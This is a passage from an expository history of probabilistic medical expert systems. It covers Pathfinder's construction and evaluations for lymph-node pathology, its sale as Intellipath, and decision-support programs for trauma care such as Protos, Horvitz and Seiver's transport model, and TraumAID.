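Heckerman randomly selected 26 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, each with a different diagnosis. All were more than four months old, to reduce the chance that Nathwani would remember them. A pathology resident examined the slides and recorded the features. Nathwani saw only the resident's list and gave his probabilities for the diseases. He then saw the three methods' answers in random order, rated each from 0 to 10, and gave his probabilities again. Heckerman excluded two cases in which the list had confused Nathwani and both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood had given every disease a probability of zero.

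Heckerman also calculated how much more harm a patient would suffer from each method's diagnosis than from the best diagnosis under Nathwani's final probabilities. He measured the harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The averages below give more weight to common diseases.

| Method | Average rating | Best diagnosis chosen | Average loss in micromorts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
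| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

Using naive Dempster–Shafer instead of simple Bayes left the average patient worse off by the equivalent of an extra 1 per cent chance of death, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The evidence that simple Bayes was better than odds-likelihood is much weaker. The two had the same average loss, and the difference between their ratings had a p-value of 0.07, which Heckerman called significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Nathwani preferred odds-likelihood in five cases. In those cases, simple Bayes seems to have counted related findings twice and produced overconfident probabilities, while the flatter probabilities from odds-likelihood partly hid the same error.

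Nathwani supplied both the probabilities and the standard for judging the results, so the test measured how well each method reproduced his conclusions from his own estimates. It could not detect errors in those estimates. It is also weak evidence against the Dempster–Shafer theory in general, because Heckerman says that the people who devised this version, himself included, knew little about the subject at the time. But it gave the team a good reason to use probability, which required no more from the expert than the alternatives did.

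### Zeros and the order of the questions

Early tests also exposed two faults in the way the team had questioned Nathwani. One was that he gave a probability of zero too readily. In more than 10 per cent of the preliminary test cases, the program missed the correct disease because the patient had a feature that he had rated impossible in that disease when it was only unlikely. A single zero rules out a disease, however strongly the other findings favour it. For example, Nathwani had said that certain clusters of histiocytes (scavenger cells) never occurred in most of the diseases. While evaluating the program, he saw small numbers of them where he hadn't expected any, and after watching for them in his daily work for a year, he gave better figures.

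The other fault was the order of the questions. Nathwani had gone through all the features of one disease before moving on to the next. He turned out to prefer comparing one feature at a time across all the diseases, so he reassessed the whole table in that order, paying close attention to unlikely events.

The new table had 16,620 probabilities, more than two for each disease-feature pair because many features had more than two possible values. Nathwani supplied them in 35 to 40 hours, or about seven a minute, though many were probably zeros or repeats of the previous answer.

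### Similarity networks

The program still assumed that features were independent given the disease. In 1986 Heckerman and Nathwani tried to replace simple Bayes with a belief network, but they failed before reaching the probabilities because Nathwani could not say where all the arrows should go. When asked whether one feature affected the chance of seeing another, he sometimes replied that he had never thought about the two together. He used each feature to tell apart the diseases in a different group, and he never confused the two groups.

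Heckerman's solution was the similarity network, in which the expert compares only diseases that are easy to confuse. He illustrates it with a patient aged between 5 and 18 who comes to an emergency room with a severe sore throat. The five possible causes are viral pharyngitis (a viral throat infection), strep throat, mononucleosis, tonsillar cellulitis (a spreading infection of the tonsil) and peritonsillar abscess (a pocket of pus beside the tonsil).

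1. The expert links diseases that resemble each other until there is a path between any two of them. Four links are enough here.
2. For each link, the expert supposes that the patient has one of those two diseases and draws a small belief network containing only the findings that help to tell them apart.
3. The computer lays the small networks on top of one another. Any finding or arrow that appears in one of them appears in the full network.

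The small network for cellulitis and abscess includes a muffled voice and spots on the palate, with no arrows between findings. The network for strep throat and viral pharyngitis has several such arrows. Even when the disease is known, the chance of seeing pus on the tonsils depends on whether one tonsil, both or neither is affected, so the expert draws an arrow between those findings. Arrows also run from fever and from abdominal pain to "toxic appearance", meaning that the patient looks seriously ill. Fever has no arrow from the disease, because temperature alone doesn't separate these two infections, but it is included because a doctor needs to know the temperature to judge what a toxic appearance means.

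If two findings never appear in the same small network, the full network has no arrow between them. Nathwani therefore no longer faced the questions he had been unable to answer. Heckerman proved that, under certain conditions, the full network follows from the expert's answers about pairs of diseases. Comparing those answers can also reveal contradictions. Suppose an expert treats two findings as independent when comparing strep throat with mononucleosis, but as dependent in both diseases when comparing strep throat with viral pharyngitis. Both comparisons include patients with strep throat, so one of the judgements must be wrong.

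The proof requires that each patient has exactly one of the diseases, the links connect all the diseases, the arrows never form a loop, no arrow leads into the disease, and no probability is zero. Only the last condition caused real trouble, because Pathfinder had many zeros. The proof therefore did not cover it, and Nathwani spent more than eight hours checking the full network directly, a process he called "quite painful".

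Most of Pathfinder's small networks contained few features. To distinguish mixed-cellularity Hodgkin's disease from another type, for example, Nathwani needed only four, all types of abnormal cell. The software, SimNet, copied existing arrows into each new network where they applied. After Nathwani had built about a third of the networks, most of the arrows in each new network were already in place, and he mainly had to confirm them.

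He and Heckerman also simplified the network by merging features. The number, size and position of the nucleoli (small bodies inside a cell's nucleus) had three possible values each, which makes 27 combinations. But a cell without nucleoli has none to measure or locate, and other combinations were impossible or made no difference to the diagnosis, so they replaced the three features with a single feature that had five values.

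### Partitions

Adding arrows raised the number of probabilities from 16,620 to 74,854. A second tool, the partition, reduced how many of these Nathwani had to supply. For each feature, the expert first sorts the diseases into groups within which that feature is equally probable, then gives one set of probabilities for each group instead of one for each disease.

In the sore-throat example, the expert judges that spots on the palate are likely in strep throat and tonsillar cellulitis and unlikely in the other three diseases. The expert therefore makes two assessments instead of five. The similarity network alone would not have revealed this saving, because no link directly joins any two of the three diseases in which spots are unlikely.

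If a feature depends on other features, the expert makes a separate partition for each combination of their values. "Toxic appearance" depends on fever, which has three levels, and on abdominal pain, which is present or absent, so it needs six partitions. These are three of them:

| Patient's other findings | Groups of diseases | Assessments needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild fever, no abdominal pain | Abscess and cellulitis; mononucleosis and strep; viral pharyngitis | 3 |
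| High fever, no abdominal pain | Abscess and cellulitis; mononucleosis; strep; viral pharyngitis | 4 |
| High fever and abdominal pain | Abscess and cellulitis; mononucleosis and strep; viral pharyngitis | 3 |

Without partitions, these three combinations would need 15 assessments instead of 10. The expert has to make many partitions, but the same groups recur, which reduces the work. Abscess and cellulitis stay together because both are confined to a small area, and mononucleosis and strep throat are often grouped because both affect other organs. SimNet let the expert copy a partition from one feature to another and adjust it. Nathwani spent only about four hours on all of Pathfinder's partitions.

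Partitions also prevented errors caused by small inconsistencies in Nathwani's estimates. The amount of dead tissue in a diseased node depends mainly on how aggressive the disease is. When Nathwani assessed this feature one disease at a time, he gave slightly different probabilities for equally aggressive diseases, because he could rarely reproduce a probability to more than one significant figure. The program treated these accidental differences as evidence. If the true probability is 0.30 in two diseases but the expert says 0.35 for one and 0.25 for the other, the finding wrongly multiplies the odds between them by 1.4. Five such errors in the same direction would multiply the odds by more than 5. With a partition, both diseases get the same probability.

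Nathwani compared his old and new probabilities for about ten features and strongly preferred the new ones. He could tell which were which, so his preference is only weak evidence that the new ones were better.

### What the probabilities cost

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) and Heckerman's book both report the hours, but they number the versions differently. The simple-Bayes version is Pathfinder 1 in the evaluation and Pathfinder III in the book, whose numbering includes the two earlier designs. The belief-network version is Pathfinder 2 in the evaluation and Pathfinder IV in the book.

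| | Simple version | Full version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Features | 112 | 108 |
| Listing diseases and features | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Linking similar diseases | none | 3 hours |
| Drawing the small networks | none | 32 hours |
| Probabilities in the program | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities filled in from partitions | none | 61,118 |
| Probabilities assessed by Nathwani | 16,620 | 13,736 |
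| Assessing probabilities | 35–40 hours | 39 hours |
| Total, as reported | about 48 hours | about 85 hours |

Nathwani assessed fewer probabilities for the full version than for the simple one, even though the full version contained more than four times as many. At the same pace, assessing all 74,854 would have taken him about 210 hours. Nearly all of the extra time he spent on the full version went on deciding where to put the arrows in its network.

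These totals exclude the meetings of the four specialists, the eight hours spent checking the network, the testing and correction that followed, and about 60 hours spent on the utilities. Heckerman was also present throughout, so counting his time roughly doubles the hours. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Nathwani for four months of "painstaking work" on building and evaluating the model. If that was full-time work, it comes to nearly 700 hours, about eight times the reported total.

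Even four months is much less than the 15 person-years spent on INTERNIST-1. It amounts to less than a day and a half for each disease, compared with about seven working days for INTERNIST-1. The comparison somewhat overstates Pathfinder's advantage, because the INTERNIST-1 group had to study the literature on all of internal medicine, while Nathwani could draw on his own experience of one specialty. He was also used to thinking in probabilities by the time he worked on the full version, so another expert might have been slower.

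Inventing the tools was the larger effort and took the team about three years. Without them, the team could not have built the full version even with a willing expert. This supports the idea of a knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, although the obstacle in 1986 was finding the dependencies, and the number of probabilities became a problem only after that. Later builders would not have to invent the tools again. By 1991, according to Shortliffe's foreword to the book, others had used partitions in programs for repairing jet engines and for diagnosing inefficient gas turbines.

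### Questions that experts answer well

Nathwani found likelihood ratios much harder to judge than the probability of a feature given a disease, so in the 1988 experiment the ratios were calculated from his other answers. He was also better at comparing diseases he might confuse in practice than at answering questions about lymph-node disease in general. He could quickly decide whether a feature had the same probability in two diseases, even when he couldn't state that probability precisely.

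Another useful technique was to break a difficult question into easier ones. In the simple version, Nathwani had to say how probable each colour of cytoplasm (the material around a cell's nucleus) was in the large lymphoid cells of a given disease. The answer depended on which type of large cell predominated, so he had to average over the types in his head. In the full version, he gave the probability of each type and then the probability of each colour given the type. This took more numbers, but each was easier to judge. Suppose one type predominates in 70 per cent of patients and has dark cytoplasm 90 per cent of the time, while the other type has it 20 per cent of the time. The program then calculates the overall probability of dark cytoplasm as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

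Working through pairs of diseases also reminded Nathwani of several useful features that he had forgotten to include in the simple version. If he later couldn't remember why a feature mattered, SimNet highlighted the pairs of diseases that the feature helped to distinguish.

### Errors from later changes

The extra arrows made the table harder to change safely. For example, Nathwani judged that cat-scratch disease, a bacterial infection, always produces some dead tissue in the node, so he gave the absence of dead tissue a probability of zero. Another feature, the break-up of cell nuclei, depends on whether there is dead tissue, so he had no reason to assess it for cat-scratch disease without dead tissue. SimNet stored zeros there to mark the combination as impossible.

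If he later sees an exception and changes the first zero to 0.01, the combination becomes possible, but the probabilities for broken-up nuclei are still zero. When a pathologist reports no dead tissue and then reports anything about the nuclei, the program multiplies by zero and rules out cat-scratch disease. The correction therefore fails in the patients it was meant to help, unless somebody also fills in the other probabilities.

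Heckerman and Nathwani checked for such errors but still made several when revising the table. They found one when the full version did worse than the simple one on a test case. Heckerman proposed that SimNet should show impossible combinations in grey and prompt for the missing probabilities whenever a user changed a zero. The simple version could not contain such errors, because each of its probabilities depended only on the disease.

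## Pathfinder's accuracy, its utilities and its sale as Intellipath

The full version of Pathfinder took nearly 40 hours longer to build than the simple one. In their evaluation, Heckerman and Nathwani asked whether the full version was more accurate, why, and whether the improvement was worth the extra hours.

They took cases in sequence from a large library of those that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani, leaving out only cases with missing slides or no lymph-node tissue. They selected more than 100 but had time for only 53. Doyen Nguyen, a community pathologist, examined the slides and entered what she saw into both versions. She could follow either version's suggestions about what to look for next, and check more than 4,000 video images if she was unsure of a feature. Nguyen had recently completed a fellowship with Nathwani, so she knew his terms better than most users would.

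### Ratings and the reasons for them

For each case, Nathwani saw Nguyen's list of features and the probabilities from the two versions, unlabeled and in random order. He rated from 0 to 10 how well each set of probabilities matched his own beliefs. The full version averaged 8.94 and the simple version 7.99, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007).

Heckerman and Nathwani then looked for the cause in each case where the two ratings differed by more than 1.5. The full version had done better in 12 of these cases, and in some of those 12 the difference had several causes.

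| Reason the full version did better | Cases, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Nathwani gave better probabilities for a feature when he could take another feature into account | 5 |
| Partitions had improved the probabilities | 4 |
| The patient had features that depended on each other | 3 |
| Nathwani had learned more since building the simple version | 2 |
| The full version distinguished subtypes of a disease | 1 |
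| The probabilities were better for unknown reasons | 2 |

The arrows were meant to stop the program counting related evidence twice, but this helped directly in only three cases. Better probabilities helped more often. In five cases the arrows helped by breaking a hard question into easier ones, as with the colour of cytoplasm. Nathwani's extra experience contributed in two cases, and it would also have improved a revised simple version.

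The case with subtypes involved necrotising lymphadenitis, an inflammation that kills tissue in the node. One subtype, Kikuchi's, sometimes shows no dead tissue but never has many plasma cells. The other always shows dead tissue and sometimes has many plasma cells. A node with no dead tissue and many plasma cells therefore can't have either subtype. Suppose the subtypes are equally common, 20 per cent of Kikuchi's cases show no dead tissue, and 40 per cent of the others have many plasma cells. A program that merges the subtypes stores probabilities of 0.10 for "no dead tissue" and 0.20 for "many plasma cells", then multiplies them to get 0.02 for a combination that never occurs.

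The simple version did better in three cases. One was the case that exposed a mistake in the full version's revised table. Heckerman and Nathwani traced the other two to particular probabilities that had become worse for reasons they couldn't identify.

### How Nathwani put a number on each mistake

A one-point difference in the ratings doesn't show how much a patient would gain. To measure that, the researchers needed a utility for every combination of actual disease and diagnosis.

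These utilities should be the patient's, but Nathwani supplied them because he knew the consequences of each mistake. He also had professional reasons to care about errors that don't affect the patient. Some lymph-node diseases have the same treatment and outlook, but telling them apart helps research, and a wrong diagnosis can bring embarrassment or a lawsuit. To set these concerns aside, he imagined having each disease himself.

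The outcomes ranged from two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics to a missed cancer. Putting them on one scale by simply asking for prices leads to absurd results. Someone who would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000 would, if the price rose in proportion to the risk, agree to be killed for $10 million. The decision analyst Ronald Howard had proposed a model in which the price is proportional only for small risks, typically below 1 in 1,000. Beyond some level of risk, no amount of money is enough. Heckerman used this model to question Nathwani in three steps:

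1. Nathwani said how much he would pay to avoid chances of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. The median answer worked out at $20 per micromort, or $20 million for a whole life, in 1988 dollars.
2. For minor outcomes, he said how much he would pay to avoid them. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, for example, the antibiotics were as bad as 5 micromorts.
3. For major outcomes, he imagined a magic pill. Suppose he has Hodgkin's disease and a pathologist has diagnosed mononucleosis. The pill will either cure him or kill him immediately and painlessly. He named the chance of death at which he would be indifferent between taking the pill and staying as he was. A chance of 0.2 would make the mistake as bad as 200,000 micromorts.

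A common scale lets the program compare a small chance of serious harm with a mild but certain harm. If the probability of syphilis is 0.001 and taking antibiotics is as bad as 5 micromorts, treatment is worthwhile when leaving syphilis untreated is worse than 5,000 micromorts.

The price of $20 per micromort is approximate. Nathwani's answers in the first step were proportional to the risk only to within a factor of two, and most of the risks were larger than those for which proportionality holds in Howard's model.

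Nathwani sorted the diseases into 36 groups, each containing diseases with the same treatment and outlook, which reduced the number of utilities from 3,600 to 1,296. He and Heckerman then split many of these utilities into reusable parts, such as the harm of delaying treatment or of having unnecessary surgery. This avoided more than 80 per cent of the assessments, leaving about 260 at most. Assessing these still took about 60 hours, or at least 14 minutes each, compared with about ten seconds for each probability in the full version. The utilities therefore took longer to obtain than the probabilities, although the usual explanation for the limited adoption of these programs concerns the probabilities.

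### Why Pathfinder did not recommend a diagnosis

The team decided not to let Pathfinder use the utilities to recommend a diagnosis. Heckerman and colleagues found that the recommendation could change significantly when they replaced one patient's utilities with another's, and questioning every patient would have taken far too long. Pathfinder therefore displayed the probabilities and left the diagnosis to the pathologist.

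A pathologist normally tells the surgeon that the patient has a particular disease. Heckerman and colleagues hoped that pathologists would use Pathfinder to report probabilities instead, which surgeons were not used to receiving. Their long-term goal was for all the doctors and the patient to choose a treatment using a shared decision model.

Pathfinder did use the utilities to suggest which feature to look for next, because these suggestions depended much less on the patient's preferences. In an informal study, the team compared them with those of a second version that had only two utilities, 1 if the diagnosis was correct about whether the disease was benign or malignant and 0 if it was not. The suggestions were often similar, so in consultations a rule that needed no elicitation could largely replace the utilities that Nathwani had spent 60 hours providing.

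### The loss per patient

The detailed utilities were more important for the evaluation. Nathwani gave his own probabilities for the diseases in each case, using only Nguyen's list of features, and these served as the gold standard. The researchers calculated each version's loss as Heckerman had in 1988, by comparing the harm from its diagnosis with the harm from the best diagnosis under Nathwani's probabilities.

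Suppose he gives a dangerous lymphoma a probability of 0.10 and a benign condition 0.90. Missing the lymphoma is as bad as 200,000 micromorts, and treating the benign condition as lymphoma is as bad as 10,000. Diagnosing the benign condition then has an expected harm of 20,000 micromorts and diagnosing lymphoma 9,000, so lymphoma is the better diagnosis. An error in a program's probabilities matters only if it changes the diagnosis. A program that gave lymphoma a probability of 0.01 would choose the benign condition, for a loss of 11,000 micromorts, but one that gave it 0.06 would still choose lymphoma and lose nothing.

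| | Simple version | Full version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best diagnosis agreed with the gold standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss in micromorts | 340 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 1,684 | 104 |

At $20 per micromort, the difference of 324 is worth about $6,500 per case to the patient, though Heckerman and Nathwani gave the figure as approximately $6,000. They valued their combined time at $400 an hour, so the 40 extra hours cost $16,000 and would pay for themselves after three cases.

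The estimate of $6,000 is very uncertain. The difference in losses had a p-value of 0.08, which misses the usual threshold, and depends heavily on a few cases. The mean and standard deviation imply that a single case accounted for at least 8,500 of the simple version's total loss of about 18,000 micromorts. Without that case, the benefit would be less than $3,700 per patient. But even if the true benefit were a hundredth of the estimate, the extra hours would pay for themselves after about 250 cases.

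### What the gold standard left out

Like the 1988 comparison, the evaluation could not detect errors in Nathwani's estimates, because he had also supplied the gold standard. If the program combined the evidence better than he did, the difference counted as an error by the program.

Heckerman and Nathwani nevertheless concluded that they had "strong evidence" that the full version was at least as accurate as its expert. They based this partly on a test comparing its losses with Nathwani's, which were zero by definition. The test gave a p-value of 0.125, which is weak support because the full version disagreed with Nathwani in only three cases. The p-value is roughly the chance that a random shuffle would put all three losses on the program's side, or one in eight, and it would have been about the same if all three mistakes had been fatal. Koller's *Application*, a set of course slides, later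 said the 50 agreements were with an "expert panel", which makes the result sound more independent than it was.

Heckerman and Nathwani had considered using the patient's true disease as the standard instead. One difficulty was that luck could affect a program's score. Suppose that, given the features, the true probabilities are 0.7 for Hodgkin's disease and 0.3 for mononucleosis, and the patient has mononucleosis. A program that gave exactly those probabilities would score worse than one that overestimated the probability of mononucleosis. Such luck averages out over many cases.

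The more serious problem was that the result depended on who examined the slides. Specialists often recognise a disease at once and then report mainly the features that confirm it, so both versions do well when a specialist supplies the features. Other pathologists miss or misread some features. In a separate study that used the true disease as the standard, a non-specialist's errors in reading the slides completely hid the difference between the two versions.

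This finding limits the $6,000 estimate, which measures the value of the full version if the list of features is taken as given. But a patient needs a correct diagnosis of the tissue, and for a general pathologist working without help, better probabilities might have made no noticeable difference until the pathologist also got better at reading slides.

### Pathologists with and without the program

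Nathwani and his co-authors tested Pathfinder with other pathologists in *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology* (1997). Two experts had agreed on a diagnosis for each of 30 biopsies. Nineteen pathologists examined one slide from each biopsy, 15 with Pathfinder and 15 without. One group used the program for the first half and the other for the second, and both groups received training before each half.

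| | First 15 slides | Other 15 slides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pathologists who started with Pathfinder | 35% correct, with Pathfinder | 37% correct, without |
| Nine pathologists who started without it | 27% correct, without | 44% correct, with Pathfinder |

Overall, the pathologists were right 40 per cent of the time with Pathfinder and 32 per cent without it (p = 0.02). On the same slides, the pathologists with Pathfinder were ahead by 8 points in the first half and 7 in the second. The second group improved by more, from 27 to 44 per cent, but its two sets of slides were different, and the extra improvement probably came from practice, training or easier slides.

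Pathfinder was significantly better than the pathologists at working out what a given set of features implied. After using it, the pathologists were also less likely to report features incompatible with every disease. But they still got 60 per cent of the slides wrong with its help, whereas the full version had agreed with Nathwani in 94 per cent of the earlier cases. Misread features probably explain much of this gap, because the earlier evaluation took the features as given. Errors in Nathwani's probabilities may also have contributed, since they could count against the program in the 1997 study.

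The team had planned a larger randomised trial with general pathologists at several centres, along with a study of the pathologists' attitudes to such programs, according to a grant description on Grantome, a research funding database. The 1997 study is the only trial among the publications listed under the grant. It may be a reduced form of the planned trial, since it measured the two skills named in the proposal, reading features and combining them. There seems to be no published report of a larger trial, or of any trial that followed patients to see whether they benefited.

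### Intellipath

The Pathfinder team rewrote the program for MS-DOS computers, and in 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling it in North America as Intellipath. It came with a videodisc of images, text about diseases and features, references to the literature and an automatic report generator. Users who were unsure of a feature could call up typical and atypical examples, so the package addressed errors in reading slides as well as errors in reasoning. *Integrated Expert Systems and Videodisc in Surgical Pathology* (1990), by Nathwani, Heckerman and colleagues, presented Intellipath as a tool for learning and teaching as well as diagnosis.

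Heckerman and colleagues called Intellipath a commercial success and reported about 200 users in 1992. That was a small share of the many thousands of pathologists in North America, and some users were trainees. By then Intellipath also had versions for eight other tissues, including breast, bone, skin and stomach, and for loose cells from the lung and thyroid. Stanford University's *Pathfinder*, an undated teaching slide, puts the eventual total at about 20 types of tissue and names Chapman & Hall as a publisher.

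The range of Intellipath versions is evidence against the usual explanation that expert-supplied probabilities limited adoption. Each tissue has its own diseases and features, so it needed its own probability table, and the builders produced ten more tables within about four years of the first sale. In the preface to his 1991 book, Heckerman wrote that normative systems were uncommon because they had been difficult to build and use. His tools made them much easier to build. Shortliffe, whose own MYCIN had avoided formal probabilities, wrote in the foreword that Heckerman's work had convinced him such methods were practical. The tools led to more versions of Intellipath, but most pathologists did not come to use it routinely.

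Some of the criticism came from people who knew the program well. Lawrence Diamond had assisted with the 53-case evaluation, and Nguyen had entered its features. In *Are Normative Expert Systems Appropriate for Diagnostic Pathology?*, Diamond, Mishka and colleagues (1995), including Nguyen, argued that diagnosis is problem solving and that probability is better suited to choosing a treatment. They wrote that Bayesian programs typically ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 60 to 70 per cent of cases, partly because they did not use knowledge as an expert does.

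Diamond and Nguyen tested their own rival program, which matched cases to diagnostic patterns, on 57 lymph-node biopsies. It was right at least 93 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 72 per cent for an edition of Intellipath. They attributed its lead partly to fewer errors in its stored knowledge and to better use of several kinds of evidence. The result therefore doesn't show that probability was the wrong method.

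There seems to be no published account of when or why Intellipath went off the market. One possible cause is the new lymphoma classification that the International Lymphoma Study Group published in 1994, which defined many of these cancers partly by antibody tests and genetic changes. Pathfinder would have needed a revised list of diseases and new probabilities for those that were redefined. But this work was manageable. The full version took about 85 hours for 63 diseases, so replacing all 18 of its non-Hodgkin lymphomas at the same pace would have taken about 24 hours, plus testing. Intellipath's builders had also adapted it once already, for an edition that used the Kiel classification, an older system used mainly in Europe.

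Antibody tests may have mattered more, because they reduced the need to diagnose from the tissue's appearance alone. Pathfinder could use such results, since more than 30 of its features came from sources other than microscopy, including immunological tests. In 1990 Nathwani and colleagues expected pathologists to use these methods together with the program. Still, most of its features described what a pathologist sees on an ordinary stained slide, and both the 53-case evaluation and the 1997 study relied on such slides. No direct evidence links either development to the end of Intellipath, and a new lymphoma classification can't explain what happened to the versions for skin or stomach.

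## Decision support in trauma care

Pathfinder's utilities depended on the patient's disease and on the diagnosis, but not on how long the pathologist took to reach it. In trauma care, delay itself does harm, because a patient bleeding internally may die while doctors look for the source. Rapid, expert care could prevent 30 to 40 per cent of deaths from injury, according to research cited in *TraumAID* (Webber, Clarke and colleagues, 1990).

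Webber, Rymon and Clarke point out in *Flexible Support for Trauma Management Through Goal-Directed Reasoning and Planning* (1991) that many trauma patients have several injuries, each with its own tests and treatments, and the doctor can't attend to them all at once. Diagnosis and treatment also overlap. A chest tube treats a collection of blood, but if the blood keeps coming, the doctor learns that the bleeding is massive and needs a different treatment.

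### Putting a price on delay

A time-dependent utility changes with when the doctor acts. Horvitz had studied such utilities before he worked on trauma. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe Protos, an experimental program that weighed the benefit of calculating for longer against the harm of treating the patient later. They assessed that harm with a version of the magic-pill question that Heckerman had put to Nathwani. The decision maker answered it twice, first supposing that ordinary treatment would start immediately and then supposing that it would start later. The difference between the two answers was the harm from the delay.

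Geoffrey Rutledge, an emergency physician, supplied the medical expertise himself. If he would accept a 0.10 chance of death with immediate treatment and a 0.16 chance with treatment ten minutes later, the delay adds 60,000 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), or 100 per second. The program could fit a straight line or an exponential curve to a series of such answers, and it could adjust the rate of loss for the patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.

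In one test problem, the patient might have had a life-threatening breathing disorder that required dangerous ventilation therapy. Protos stopped calculating after 20 seconds and advised against the therapy. When Horvitz and Rutledge lowered the penalty for delay, it continued for 40 seconds and gave the same advice. The delay in these examples came only from the computer's calculations, and faster methods could already solve networks of this size.

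### Which patient to move first

Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, applied the idea to the longer delay before an injured person reaches a trauma centre. Adam Seiver worked in critical care at Stanford's department of surgery. A full model would need probabilities for how each injury develops from one moment to the next, with and without treatment. Horvitz and Seiver replaced all of these with a single utility for each combination of action, injury and elapsed time, written u(A, H, t). The cost of waiting until time t is then:

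cost of delay = [Σ P(H) × u(A, H, now), for the best action now] − [Σ P(H) × u(A, H, t), for the best action at time t]

A belief network calculated the probability of each injury from signs that a paramedic could recognise. For each class of injury, trauma experts estimated a curve showing how the patient's chance of long-term survival fell as the time from injury to arrival at the centre increased. They had to supply far fewer estimates than a full model would have required. Five points on each curve for ten classes of injury, for example, would be only 50 numbers.

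Horvitz and Seiver illustrate the program with an unconscious motorcyclist. His most likely problem was severe, permanent brain damage, which fast transport would not usually help. But there was also a 0.1 probability that he was bleeding inside the skull, in which case fast transport would help. The survival figures below are invented, and so is the second patient, who is waiting for the same helicopter.

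| Patient and possible injury | Probability | Survival if treated after 20 minutes | Survival if treated after 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorcyclist: permanent brain damage | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Motorcyclist: bleeding inside the skull | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Second patient: slow bleeding in the abdomen | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Second patient: bruising only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

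Waiting the extra 40 minutes lowers the motorcyclist's overall chance of survival from 0.17 to 0.13, and the second patient's from 0.975 to 0.955. The delay reduces the motorcyclist's chance by twice as much, so the helicopter should take him first, even though faster transport can't help with his most likely injury.

The curves weren't straight lines, so the harm from another ten minutes' delay depended on how long ago the injury had happened. If nobody knew the time of injury, the program could average over the possible times.

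### Acting now or waiting for a test

Horvitz and Seiver calculated the cost of delay for transport decisions. Their program also recommended further findings to look for, ranked by value of information. The two calculations are easy to combine because the cost of delay can replace the fixed cost of a test in Gorry's rule.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a patient has a 0.3 chance of internal bleeding. If there is bleeding, an immediate operation gives a 0.90 chance of survival, which drops by 0.01 for every minute of delay, while observation gives a 0.40 chance. If there is no bleeding, the patient has a 0.97 chance of surviving the operation and is certain to survive observation.

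- Operating now gives 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.949.
- Observing gives 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.82.
- Waiting t minutes for a perfect scan, then operating only if it shows bleeding, gives 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.01t) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.97 − 0.003t.

The scan is worth waiting for if it takes less than seven minutes. If the probability of survival fell by only 0.002 a minute, the scan would be worth a wait of up to 35 minutes. Both limits would be shorter if the scan were imperfect.

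Paramedics face a similar choice between treating a patient at the scene and leaving for the hospital at once, known as "load and go". Horvitz and Seiver proposed expressing the benefit of treatment at the scene as the minutes it takes off the injury's effective duration. If giving fluids requires 5 minutes but takes 8 off the effective duration, the paramedic should give them. If it requires 10 minutes because the veins are hard to find, it is better to leave.

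The model assumed that each patient had one primary problem, the most critical one. Horvitz and Seiver acknowledged that this ignored the extra urgency of having several problems at once. The model could therefore compare patients who needed the same helicopter, but it was less suited to deciding which of one patient's injuries to treat first.

Horvitz and Seiver called the program experimental and reported no trial on patients or comparison with experts. Nori and colleagues list trauma care among the fields in which normative systems reached expert-level performance, but Horvitz and Seiver's paper contains no measurements to support that claim. The paper is also poor evidence that the work of eliciting probabilities kept such programs out of use. Horvitz and Seiver had found a way to reduce that work, and a hospital would have wanted to see a trial before adopting the program.

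### TraumAID's rules

TraumAID did reach patients, and it used no probabilities. Bonnie Webber, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and John Clarke, who directed the trauma centre at the Medical College of Pennsylvania, began the work in about 1983, according to a 1991 report in the student newspaper The Daily Pennsylvanian. The program advised on gunshot and stab wounds to the chest and abdomen after the patient's initial resuscitation.

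Version 1.0 had 454 rules, which linked 101 findings to 61 conclusions. It omitted MYCIN's certainty factors because, according to Clarke, trauma experts follow firm rules to avoid losing time deliberating. The difficulty of obtaining numbers was not the stated reason.

Some rules used easily obtained findings to suggest a diagnosis, and others specified what would confirm it. For example, a chest wound with muffled heart sounds led the program to consider pericardial tamponade, in which fluid around the heart prevents the heart from filling. The program would then request a test for that condition and reason again from the result. It therefore performed sequential diagnosis without calculating the value of a test. Its builders had instead limited testing by starting from the available treatments and working back to the diagnoses and findings that would call for them.

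The early tests were small but favourable. Clarke, Cebula and Webber (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the program with 13 trainees on five cases. Judges who did not know where each plan came from ranked the program above every trainee. They judged only the program's plans and the care actually given to be acceptable in all five cases. In a second test, on ten chest wounds, judges rated the program's plans better than 20 of the 30 plans by chief residents and worse than 7.

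In November 1989 the trauma centre installed TraumAID 1.0 on a personal computer in its resuscitation unit. By the following August, staff had consulted it on every patient with a penetrating wound to the chest or abdomen. Webber and colleagues reviewed the first 50 cases and found the advice usually acceptable and sometimes helpful.

### Why version 1.0 could not cope with combined injuries

The right procedure for one injury can depend on the patient's other injuries. A surgeon repairing only the left carotid artery, which supplies the head, opens the chest through the breastbone. But if a second injury already requires an opening between the ribs, the surgeon should reach the artery that way too. Version 1.0 needed a separate rule for each situation, plus others to identify every injury that required an opening between the ribs.

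The builders could write such rules for the most common combinations, but the program's 61 conclusions form 1,830 pairs and 35,990 groups of three. In most of these, no conclusion affects the treatment of another, but someone has to identify the exceptions. Webber and colleagues judged this impractical for a program that was also meant to cover the limbs, the head and blunt injuries.

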